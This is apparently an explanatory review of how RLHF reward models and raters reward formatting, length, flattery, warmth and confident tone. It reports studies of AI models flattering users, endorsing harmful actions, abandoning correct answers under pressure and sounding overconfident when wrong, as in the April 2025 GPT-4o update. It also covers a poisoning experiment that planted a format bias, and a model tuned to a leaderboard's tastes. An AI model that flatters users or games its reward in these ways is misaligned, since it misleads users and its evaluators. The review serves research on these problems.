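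For a cleaner test, the researchers collected answers with a given feature and paired each with a copy that had only that feature removed. They made 200 pairs for each feature and recorded how often each judge favoured the original. A judge that ignored format would choose the original about half the time.

| Judge | Bold text | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
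| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% |

All five reward models favour bold text, but they differ sharply on emojis, so the same policy could learn to use emojis or to avoid them depending on which reward model its developers chose. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately before combining them, is neutral on lists and nearly always favours bold. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several known biases. Format bias wasn't one of them, and OffsetBias prefers lists more strongly than FsfairX does.

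Bold text can also outweigh differences in content. One prompt asked for the length of the shadow cast by a 60-metre building when the sun is 22 degrees above the horizon. Both answers were correct, and GPT-4 ranked the slightly more rigorous one first. When the researchers put parts of the other answer in bold, GPT-4 ranked that answer first instead.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how little biased data it takes to produce such a preference. They started with a dataset of up to 71,600 pairs, deleted the answers that contained the format being tested, and added pairs in which the formatted version of an answer beat the plain version. Adding 0.7% of such pairs, or about 500 at most, raised the reward model's preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. The same proportion of list pairs raised its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%, and 0.14% was enough to produce most of that increase.

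This was a deliberate attack in which every added pair differed only in format and the formatted response always won. Ordinary raters also judge content and sometimes prefer the response without the formatting, so a real dataset would probably need more than 500 pairs to have the same effect. The experiment still shows how readily a reward model learns a feature that is easy to spot. Even before the attack, the model slightly favoured bold text, at 57.5%, although its preference data contained none.

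### From the reward model to the chatbot

Best-of-N sampling made bold text and lists only modestly more common. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model biased towards both formats to choose the best of 256 answers from Llama-3-8B, a small open model by Meta. Bold text appeared in 51.9% of the chosen answers, compared with 42.8% of single answers, and lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Other differences in score evidently weakened the effect of format, as in the earlier warmth example.

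Training had a larger effect, especially when the model generated new answers during training. The researchers started from a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely used bold text and trained it against the same biased reward model in three ways. Offline direct preference optimization (DPO) used one batch of answers from the starting model. Iterative DPO split the same total number of prompts into three rounds and generated new answers in each. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, generated new answers throughout.

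| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 45% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 56% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 47% | 28.8% |

Offline DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 12, and iterative DPO by about 100. When fewer than one answer in 200 contains bold text, a reward model has few chances to favor it. Once the first round makes bold text more common, the second has many more examples to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues also reset the base policy after each round, so the KL penalty restrained how much the policy changed within each round but not how much it changed overall.

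The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval tripled under iterative DPO, but scores on other tests changed much less. On grade-school maths problems, the model's score rose from 76.9% to 80.5% with iterative DPO and fell to 73.6% with PPO. Scores on a programming test stayed within a point of the original 63.4%. Some of the improvement on AlpacaEval may be real, since neither test measures how well a model explains something. But GPT-4 strongly favours bold text and lists, and correcting for length alone doesn't remove that bias.

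The same researchers reduced the bias by giving a reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for format. They penalized any correlation between the quality score and the amount of bold text, and then graded answers on quality alone. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 54.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. However, they had removed the test pairs in which only one answer used bold text or lists, so this result is weak evidence of whether the new model also ignores helpful formatting.

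### When reward models exaggerate raters' tastes

Most of these experiments compare a reward model with a neutral judge, but people aren't neutral about format either. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models directly with people on five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user.

The researchers needed pairs of answers that differed in one feature and little else. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite an answer to add more of the feature, for example by padding it with redundant phrases. Rewriting can also change other things, such as polish, so they had GPT-4o rewrite the padded answer again to remove the padding, and compared the two rewrites instead of comparing the first with the original. They made 100 pairs for each feature and took the majority view of three people on each pair. Four reward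 models then scored the same pairs.

The reward models favoured the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so the models clearly favoured these features while people slightly disliked them. Across the pairs, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

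Disagreement between the models and people varied widely by feature. They disagreed on only about 15% of pairs for structure, because people also liked the lists, but on more than half for jargon and vagueness. The training data explains some of this. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train all four reward models and found that, where only one answer had the feature, raters had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. Raters' choices on jargon were thus close to an even split, yet the reward models favoured jargon far more often than people did in the controlled test.

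Exaggeration is one explanation. Another is that the two groups were judging different things. In ordinary training data, an answer with technical terms may also be more expert, and raters could choose it for that reason. The rewritten answers isolated the jargon and probably made it more noticeable. A reward model that had learned to associate jargon with expertise would reward jargon even when the expertise was absent, the same error Gao and colleagues warned about with length.

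To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, such as jargon, and asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. They kept the original winner, so the models would learn to associate the feature with worse answers. They then continued training on these new pairs mixed with some ordinary Arena pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores hardly changed. The improvement was 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length.

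The correction went too far on structure, where the reward models had already matched people's tastes. The models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure, and from 40.6% to 44.4% on agreement with the user. Correcting every feature as if it were a fault will remove some legitimate tastes along with the quirks. The researchers corrected only the scores and did not train a chatbot on them to see whether its answers improved.

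### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Developers have a commercial reason to appeal to voters' tastes, because a high Arena ranking attracts attention. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) warns that benchmarks become easier to distort as they grow more important. The best-known dispute of this kind concerned Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025.

When Meta released Maverick, a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental stood second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users soon noticed that the public model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version (Digital Watch, *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*). In an 8 April statement responding to the incident, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena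 also released the prompts, answers and votes from more than 2,000 of its contests. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

Meta had disclosed part of this in its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes and which credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site did not specifically forbid customized models. But Meta failed to say that the freely available model might not achieve the same result. LMArena then added the public version, which ranked well behind the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*.

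Style contributed to the experimental model's success, because its rank fell when LMArena controlled for length, layout, emojis and tone. Emojis were the most conspicuous part of that style but probably not the main cause, since their coefficient across the site was negligible. Length had by far the largest coefficient, and an enthusiastic tone had a small positive one. These coefficients are averages for all the chatbots on the site, so they don't measure how much each feature added to Maverick's own score.

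It is also unclear how the model acquired this style, because neither Meta's description of it as a chat-optimized version nor LMArena's statement explains the method. Meta might have trained it on Arena votes, used a reward model that scored answers much as Arena voters would, fine-tuned it on lively examples, or given it different instructions. Only the first two would involve learning from raters' preferences. The case is good evidence that a distinctive style can accompany a high rank with voters, but much weaker evidence that RLHF produced the style by accident.

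LMArena promised to revise its policies so that evaluations would be fair and reproducible. Since September 2025, a model that its developer first tested anonymously has carried a "preliminary" label after release until it receives enough new votes. In May 2026, the site began correcting votes from ordinary chats for two biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards chatbots from the company whose chatbot wrote the earlier replies. Since June 2026, a separate leaderboard for AI agents has also used what users do, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt. These measures make the site less dependent on a single vote, though a user may also download a file because it looks impressive.

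### Whether length and layout help the reader

A recipe is easier to follow as numbered steps than as a solid paragraph, and a one-line reply to a medical question may omit something important. Raters who choose the longer or better-organized answer in these cases are judging well. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate goal because longer answers can be more informative. If so, much of what looks like a quirk would be good judgment, and a chatbot without it would be worse.

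The evidence supports this view better for layout than for length. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people preferred structured answers about as often as the reward models scored them higher, even though the rewriting was meant to keep the content the same. The reward models' preference for structure is therefore hard to dismiss as a mistake. But participants only said which answer they preferred, and nobody checked whether they understood or remembered more of it.

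Length seems to be useful mainly when it adds information. Reward models disagreed substantially with people about padded answers, and choosing the longest of eight answers gave no clear benefit on two of Singhal and colleagues' three datasets. On Stack, a reward model trained on data balanced for length led to 148-token answers, shorter than the base policy's. The simulated annotators preferred these to the 257-token answers from standard training 57% of the time. Penalizing length directly was less successful, and training failed altogether in two of the three settings.

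Preferences can also reward length at the expense of accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave human and AI judges deliberately flawed answers, and found that the judges sometimes rated answers with factual errors above those that were too short or ungrammatical. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) reports that AI judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. The win rates in this section that come from AI judges are therefore weaker evidence, including those that favour shorter answers.

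Raters are sometimes right to like lists and detail, but that depends on the question. FsfairX, however, scored bold text higher in 95.5% of pairs based on ordinary Arena prompts, and emphasis is unlikely to have helped the reader in nearly all of them. Training on such scores would add headings and bullet points to recipes, where they help, but also to the answer about the date on a cover letter, which needs only a sentence.

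## Agreement, praise and warmth: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Whether a chatbot's answer is too agreeable depends on what the user believes and whether the user is right. A program therefore cannot detect the problem from the answer alone, as it can with word counts or bullet points, and testers can miss it too. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company had added users' ratings to the model's training and then relied on users' reactions to decide whether to release the update.

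### The update and its reversal

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of the company's two accounts, calls the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Many of them had started asking for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier. OpenAI's published rules of behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, so this behaviour was a quirk in the sense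 that the developers would not endorse it.

OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them in one model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users don't rate the new answers a model writes during training, so OpenAI must have had some way to predict their ratings, but it has not said how.

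A thumbs-up carries less information than a preference pair. A rater comparing two answers may notice that one corrects a mistake the other misses. A user who clicks thumbs-up has usually seen only one answer, and if it confirms a mistaken belief, the user sees nothing to contradict it. OpenAI still considers thumbs feedback useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

### Good test results and uneasy testers

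Before release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour. The company also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and recording their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. Those users seemed to like the model. But such tests can't reveal a bias in what users like, because they depend on the same judgments as the new reward.

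Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch reported that this one's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' vague unease against favourable numbers and launched the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

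OpenAI has since promised to treat personality and other behavioural problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also plans to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but that would help only with flattery that people eventually tire of.

### How far the thumbs were to blame

OpenAI is the only source for what it changed and what its tests showed, and it is well placed to know both. Its explanation of the cause is less certain. In its shorter account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer one, published on 2 May, it was more cautious. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed, and it believed that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably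 amplified the shift. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Changes that look harmless separately can have this effect together. Suppose agreeable answers score 0.30 lower on average than candid ones under the primary signal, a reward tilt of −0.30, and each of three changes adds 0.12. Any one change leaves the tilt at −0.18, but all three bring it to +0.06. If 20% of the base policy's answers are agreeable and β is 5, training cuts their share to 5% without the changes and to 9% with any one of them, so a developer who tested each change separately would see agreement fall every time. With all three, training raises the share to 25%.

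These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has published no real ones. Neither of its accounts reports the obvious experiment of training the same model again without the thumbs reward. That reward may have been the main cause, or the other changes may have contributed more. The incident is strong evidence that a sycophantic model can pass tests based on users' approval, but weaker evidence that thumbs ratings made the model sycophantic.

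### Agreement in Anthropic's preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic had already examined whether raters preferred agreement. They first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and abandoned correct answers when the user doubted them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, even with the words "but I'm really not sure", one model's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

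The researchers then took 15,000 preference pairs that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated views. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. The regression works like the Bradley-Terry model, except that the difference in score is a weighted sum of the differences in features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on held-out pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

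Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so agreeing with the user raised it to at most about 56%, other things being equal. Longer answers have a similar advantage in Arena votes. However, GPT-4 supplied the descriptions of the answers, and a regression on existing data can't rule out that raters were responding to some other feature that agreeable answers often have.

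Next, Sharma and colleagues examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It had learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. The effects of optimizing against it were mixed:

- Best-of-N sampling from an earlier Claude model made it less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or to repeat their mistakes, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet.
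- During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback to their tastes.

The theory of Shapira and colleagues allows for such a reversal, because whether training increases or decreases sycophancy depends on the base policy's answers as well as on the scores. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so reinforcement learning cannot have been its only source.

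### Convincing agreement against correction

For a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They graded the misconceptions by difficulty, using the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. To make the answers that agreed with the user as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 for each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

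The Claude 2 reward model scored answers that agreed with a user's misconception above bare corrections 95% of the time. That figure overstates its bias toward agreement, because only the agreeing answers gave supporting arguments. When the corrections also explained why the user was wrong, they usually scored higher. On the hardest misconceptions, though, the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

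Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Five of them judged each pair without internet access. They were judging someone else's belief and may not have known which answer was true, so their mistakes had more to do with being persuaded by false answers than with vanity.

A final experiment used a model instructed to be sycophantic, again with 4,096 answers to each prompt. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model selected sycophantic answers about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always prefers the truth would have selected them about 25% of the time, because in those cases the samples contained no truthful answer. For roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher. Results improved when the researchers added an opening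 exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers, so the reward model could apparently tell the answers apart better than its ordinary scores suggested.

### Advice about real conflicts

Much of the harm that OpenAI described involved no factual error. For example, a model can say nothing false and still flatter a user who asks whether to apologize to a friend. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of affirmation in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o. Four were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open-weight models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral.

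The researchers gave each model three sets of prompts. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than people did. The second set held 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. The third set described harmful actions, including lying about when a document was sent and forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

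The paper's headline figure is that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because the three results average about 49 and the Reddit comparison starts from a human rate of zero, from which no percentage increase can be calculated. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the advice requests, compared with 39% for people. The rates exclude answers that neither clearly affirmed the action nor clearly declined to affirm it. On the advice requests, a typical model gave only 885 answers that counted, fewer than a third of its replies.

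Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested the effects on users. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of this chatbot to take the user's side, about as often as commercial models do, and another version not to. The table gives the estimated effects of the flattering replies on seven-point scales.

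| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" author | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Telling participants that a reply came from a person instead of an AI did not significantly change its effect on their judgment.

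Each participant saw only one kind of answer, as most ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The higher quality ratings are therefore good evidence that flattery would earn more thumbs-up. Participants also said they were more likely to return to the flattering source, so tracking return visits may not correct the problem. But they said this after one session, and the study did not measure their satisfaction a year later.

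The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The effects in the table may therefore overstate the appeal of flattery, since some participants may have disliked criticism and might have rated a tactful correction as highly as approval. The researchers also think that optimizing for user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, but they inferred this from the ratings and did not train a model on them.

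### Whether a warm tone brings agreement with it

OpenAI intended the April update to improve GPT-4o's default personality. Two studies suggest that training tends to link friendliness with lower accuracy, even though an answer can be both kind and correct.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined what a small public reward model had learned from Anthropic's preference data. They used GPT-4 to label each answer for 19 features and estimated how much each feature raised the reward model's score. Helpfulness and harmlessness, which the developers intended to reward, had large effects, but a positive tone also raised the score. When the researchers rewrote answers to sound more positive, the reward model often agreed less with the raters' choices. Even before the rewriting, it scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. Some of these disagreements were probably the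 raters' mistakes. Among the pairs where the reward model disagreed with the raters both before and after training on this data, GPT-4 agreed with the raters only 34% of the time.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 answers from real conversations in a warmer tone while keeping their meaning and facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers. They used supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF, so there were no raters choosing between answers and no reward model.

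The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on every task. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, from original rates of between 4% and 35%. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad without stating any belief about the answer.

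The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Most of the warm models did as well as before on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, so they had not simply become less capable. They wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length still left an average rise of 7.0 points. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, direct style did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing models to be warm, rather than training them to be, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

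Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. In human writing, warm language may often accompany a reluctance to contradict, so a model that learns one may pick up the other. Or raters in earlier rounds of preference training may have rewarded warmth over correctness, and fine-tuning for warmth brought out that preference. If the first explanation is right, raters who favour warmth, as those in the cover-letter example did, could make a model sycophantic even if they don't favour agreement, because the model would generalize from one to the other. Nobody has shown that this happens in RLHF, but if it does, a penalty aimed only at the raters' taste for agreement would be less effective.

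In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, however, a friendly, human-like tone had no significant effect on whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. The model's endorsement of their actions affected both. Making a model less friendly would therefore do little for users unless it also made the model more willing to disagree.

### When the rater wrote the prompt

The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' test of misconceptions did not hold those beliefs themselves. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down is usually judging an answer to their own question, and may have a stake in being right. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts favour agreement more than independent raters do. A user may also mistake agreement for competence, since an answer that repeats what they already believe looks correct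 to them.

There are reasons to doubt this conjecture. People who write the prompts know what they wanted, and some find out quickly whether the answer was right. Praise matters little to a programmer whose code crashes, for example. An independent rater may know nothing about the subject and accept the prompt's assumptions. The GPT-4o update fits the conjecture but can't confirm it, because thumbs ratings differ from contractors' comparisons in several other ways. Users have no instructions or training, choose when to click, and usually see a single answer.

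Cheng and colleagues' data don't settle the matter either. The flattering answers gained 0.46 points in rated quality when participants discussed their own conflicts, less than the 0.64 and 0.90 when they imagined someone else's. The conjecture might lead one to expect the opposite, but the live chats were longer, and the researchers chose imagined conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, so the comparison isn't fair. A useful next step would be to show the live conversations to strangers and ask them for the same ratings.

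A full test would keep the answers the same and change only the rater. Researchers could ask people about their beliefs and have those with a mistaken belief write a question about it. They could then prepare two answers of similar length and warmth, one agreeing with the mistake and one correcting it. Three people would choose between the answers: the person who wrote the question, a stranger who shares the mistaken belief and a stranger who doesn't. If the writer favours agreement more than the stranger who shares the belief, writing the question affects the choice. If those two favour agreement equally and the other stranger favours it less, the cause is the shared belief, and developers could reduce the bias by giving each prompt to raters with varied views.

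Even a modest difference between independent raters' and authors' choices could have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose independent raters choose the agreeing answer 45% of the time and authors choose it 60% of the time. If 20% of the base policy's answers agree with the user, training at β = 5 would reduce that to 8% with the independent ratings and raise it to 65% with the authors' ratings. Researchers could test this by training one reward model on each set of choices and then optimizing the same base policy against each.

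### Sycophancy measured in 2026

Cheng and colleagues published their endorsement rates in March 2026, but the rates are for GPT-4o and other models that newer releases have since replaced. They are also hard to compare with rates from other studies because researchers use the word "sycophancy" for different things. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five main ways of measuring sycophancy and criticize the field for not checking whether people perceive models' answers as sycophantic.

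The forms of sycophancy may also differ inside the model, not only in how they are defined. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three proposed forms in 948 situations where a user puts social pressure on a model. A classifier that read only the answers identified the form just 57.8% of the time. But the forms were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity from the fourteenth layer onward, and they relied on different parts of its attention mechanism. A developer who suppresses one form may therefore leave the others intact, and a single overall rate of sycophancy would not show which ones remain.

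The best recent evidence on where sycophancy arises comes from open models, whose developers release versions from several stages of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 such versions from five model families and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One kind, abandoning an answer when the user objects, was largely absent from models trained only to predict text but present in every version with further training. This suggests that it comes from post-training, but not necessarily from raters, because post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, where a model may learn to apologize and give way by imitating polite examples.

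Yao and colleagues also measured how firmly each model held its original answer. When the user objected and named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The protection that Shapira and colleagues describe therefore requires a model both to be confident in its first answer and to keep that answer when the user disagrees.

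## Confident answers that persuade raters and are wrong

Standing by an answer when a user objects is better than giving in only if the answer is right. Raters often don't know whether it is, and checking takes longer than reading, so they also go by how the answer sounds. Training on their choices can reward an assured tone or a persuasive argument even when the answer is wrong.

### Assertive and cautious answers

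Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of answers and counted the errors people noticed. They had five language models summarize news articles, describe products and explain how to do things. A hidden instruction told the models to sound authoritative and persuasive, to sound cautious and uncertain, to use technical language, or to use words suitable for a child. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, and another marked errors. Because the instructions might also change how many errors the answers actually contained, the researchers checked 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which the crowdworkers found a factual error and the share in which the researchers did.

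| Style requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found errors in the assertive answers about twice as often as in the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers found them less than a third as often. The cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Complex language had no significant effect on the number of factual errors crowdworkers reported. The researchers' figures are only rough, because the 300 answers were spread over five styles, leaving about 60 for each.

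The crowdworkers had instructions to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error. At the study's median pay of just over £13 an hour, that allows less than three minutes for both answers.

Factual errors also had little effect on overall ratings. In a separate experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misreported source material lowered it much less. The researchers also showed crowdworkers some answers to a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although a mismatched prompt doesn't make a statement false. A poor general impression had apparently influenced their judgment of the details.

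Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68, which may be partly because better answers tend to sound more assured. At a given level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. Those models differed from Llama 2 in other ways, so Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality.

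### What a confident tone tells the rater

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined preference data and found that raters were also biased against expressions of uncertainty. They identify RLHF as a key contributor to overconfidence in language models. Instructions to raters can have the opposite effect. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward humility, and the resulting model hedged too much.

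In 2023, the same researchers put multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Without special instructions, only about 5% of the answers indicated how sure the model was. When the researchers asked the models to include this, most expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong. Newer models have replaced all nine, so these rates are out of date, but the experiments on users remain more relevant.

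In one of those experiments, 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities and the opening words of an answer from an imaginary AI called Marvin. They could rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, as in "I'm certain it's", and also when it was a plain statement with no sign of confidence or doubt. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A developer would therefore gain little by training a model to stop saying "I'm certain" unless the model also expressed uncertainty.

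In a longer game, players learned after each of 50 questions whether Marvin had been right. When Marvin gave five confident wrong answers among the first 20, players scored lower even in later rounds, when its confidence was reliable again.

Trusting a confident answer is often sensible when a rater has no other information. In Zhou and colleagues' data, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and those that expressed doubt only 32% of the time. But if training rewards a confident tone, a model can sound more certain without becoming more accurate. The tone then spreads to wrong answers and raters lose a clue that used to help them, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

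### Taste and inability to check

A rater who prefers the warm cover-letter answer may know everything relevant about both answers and still like the warm one better, which makes his preference a matter of taste. A rater who chooses a false answer because it looks true wants the correct answer but can't identify it. A researcher could separate the two cases by telling raters which answer is correct and asking them to choose again. Those who change their minds had been unable to check which answer was correct, while the rest have a taste for something other than correctness.

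A preference pair doesn't record whether the rater chose an answer because they couldn't check it or because they liked its warmth, so the reward model learns from both kinds of choice in the same way. More time, better sources and more expertise help raters who can't check, but don't reduce a preference for warmth.

Even a mild preference for confidence can also lead raters to choose wrong answers if they rarely check for errors. Suppose raters choose the more confident of two answers 60% of the time when they notice no error, but always reject an answer when they notice an error in it. If the confident answer is wrong and the other is right, raters choose the confident one with probability 0.6 × (1 − d), where d is the share of errors they notice. They choose it more than half the time if they notice fewer than one error in six. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers reported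 factual errors in assertive answers less than a tenth as often as the researchers did.

### Reward models that favour stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models share this preference. They made two copies of an answer and added a high confidence rating (7 to 10) to one and a low rating (0 to 3) to the other. Two public models consistently scored the copy with the high rating above the other, whether the test set labelled the answer as better or worse. When a worse answer had the high rating and a better one the low rating, the models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they had without ratings.

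Ordinary preference data rarely contains numerical confidence ratings, so the reward models must have generalized from something else, perhaps confident wording. A reward model can reasonably lower the score of an answer whose stated confidence is 2 out of 10, but it is harder to justify raising a bad answer's score because the stated confidence is 9.

Leng and colleagues found a similar change in chatbots. They asked two open models, before and after preference training, to rate their confidence in their answers to common-sense questions. The ratings varied widely before training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards. In further tests, standard PPO generally made models more accurate but increased their calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence.

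The researchers tried two repairs. One retrains the reward model so that a better answer scores higher when it comes with high confidence, and a worse answer scores higher when it comes with low confidence. The other keeps the reward model and changes the reward to

r + 2 × (r − r̄) × (c − 0.5)

Here r is the answer's score without the confidence rating, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If the model states 90% confidence, an answer gains 0.8 if it scores one point above average and loses 0.8 if it scores one point below.

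Both repairs reduced calibration error in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Compared with standard PPO, retraining the reward model cut Llama 3 8B's calibration error on grade-school maths by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

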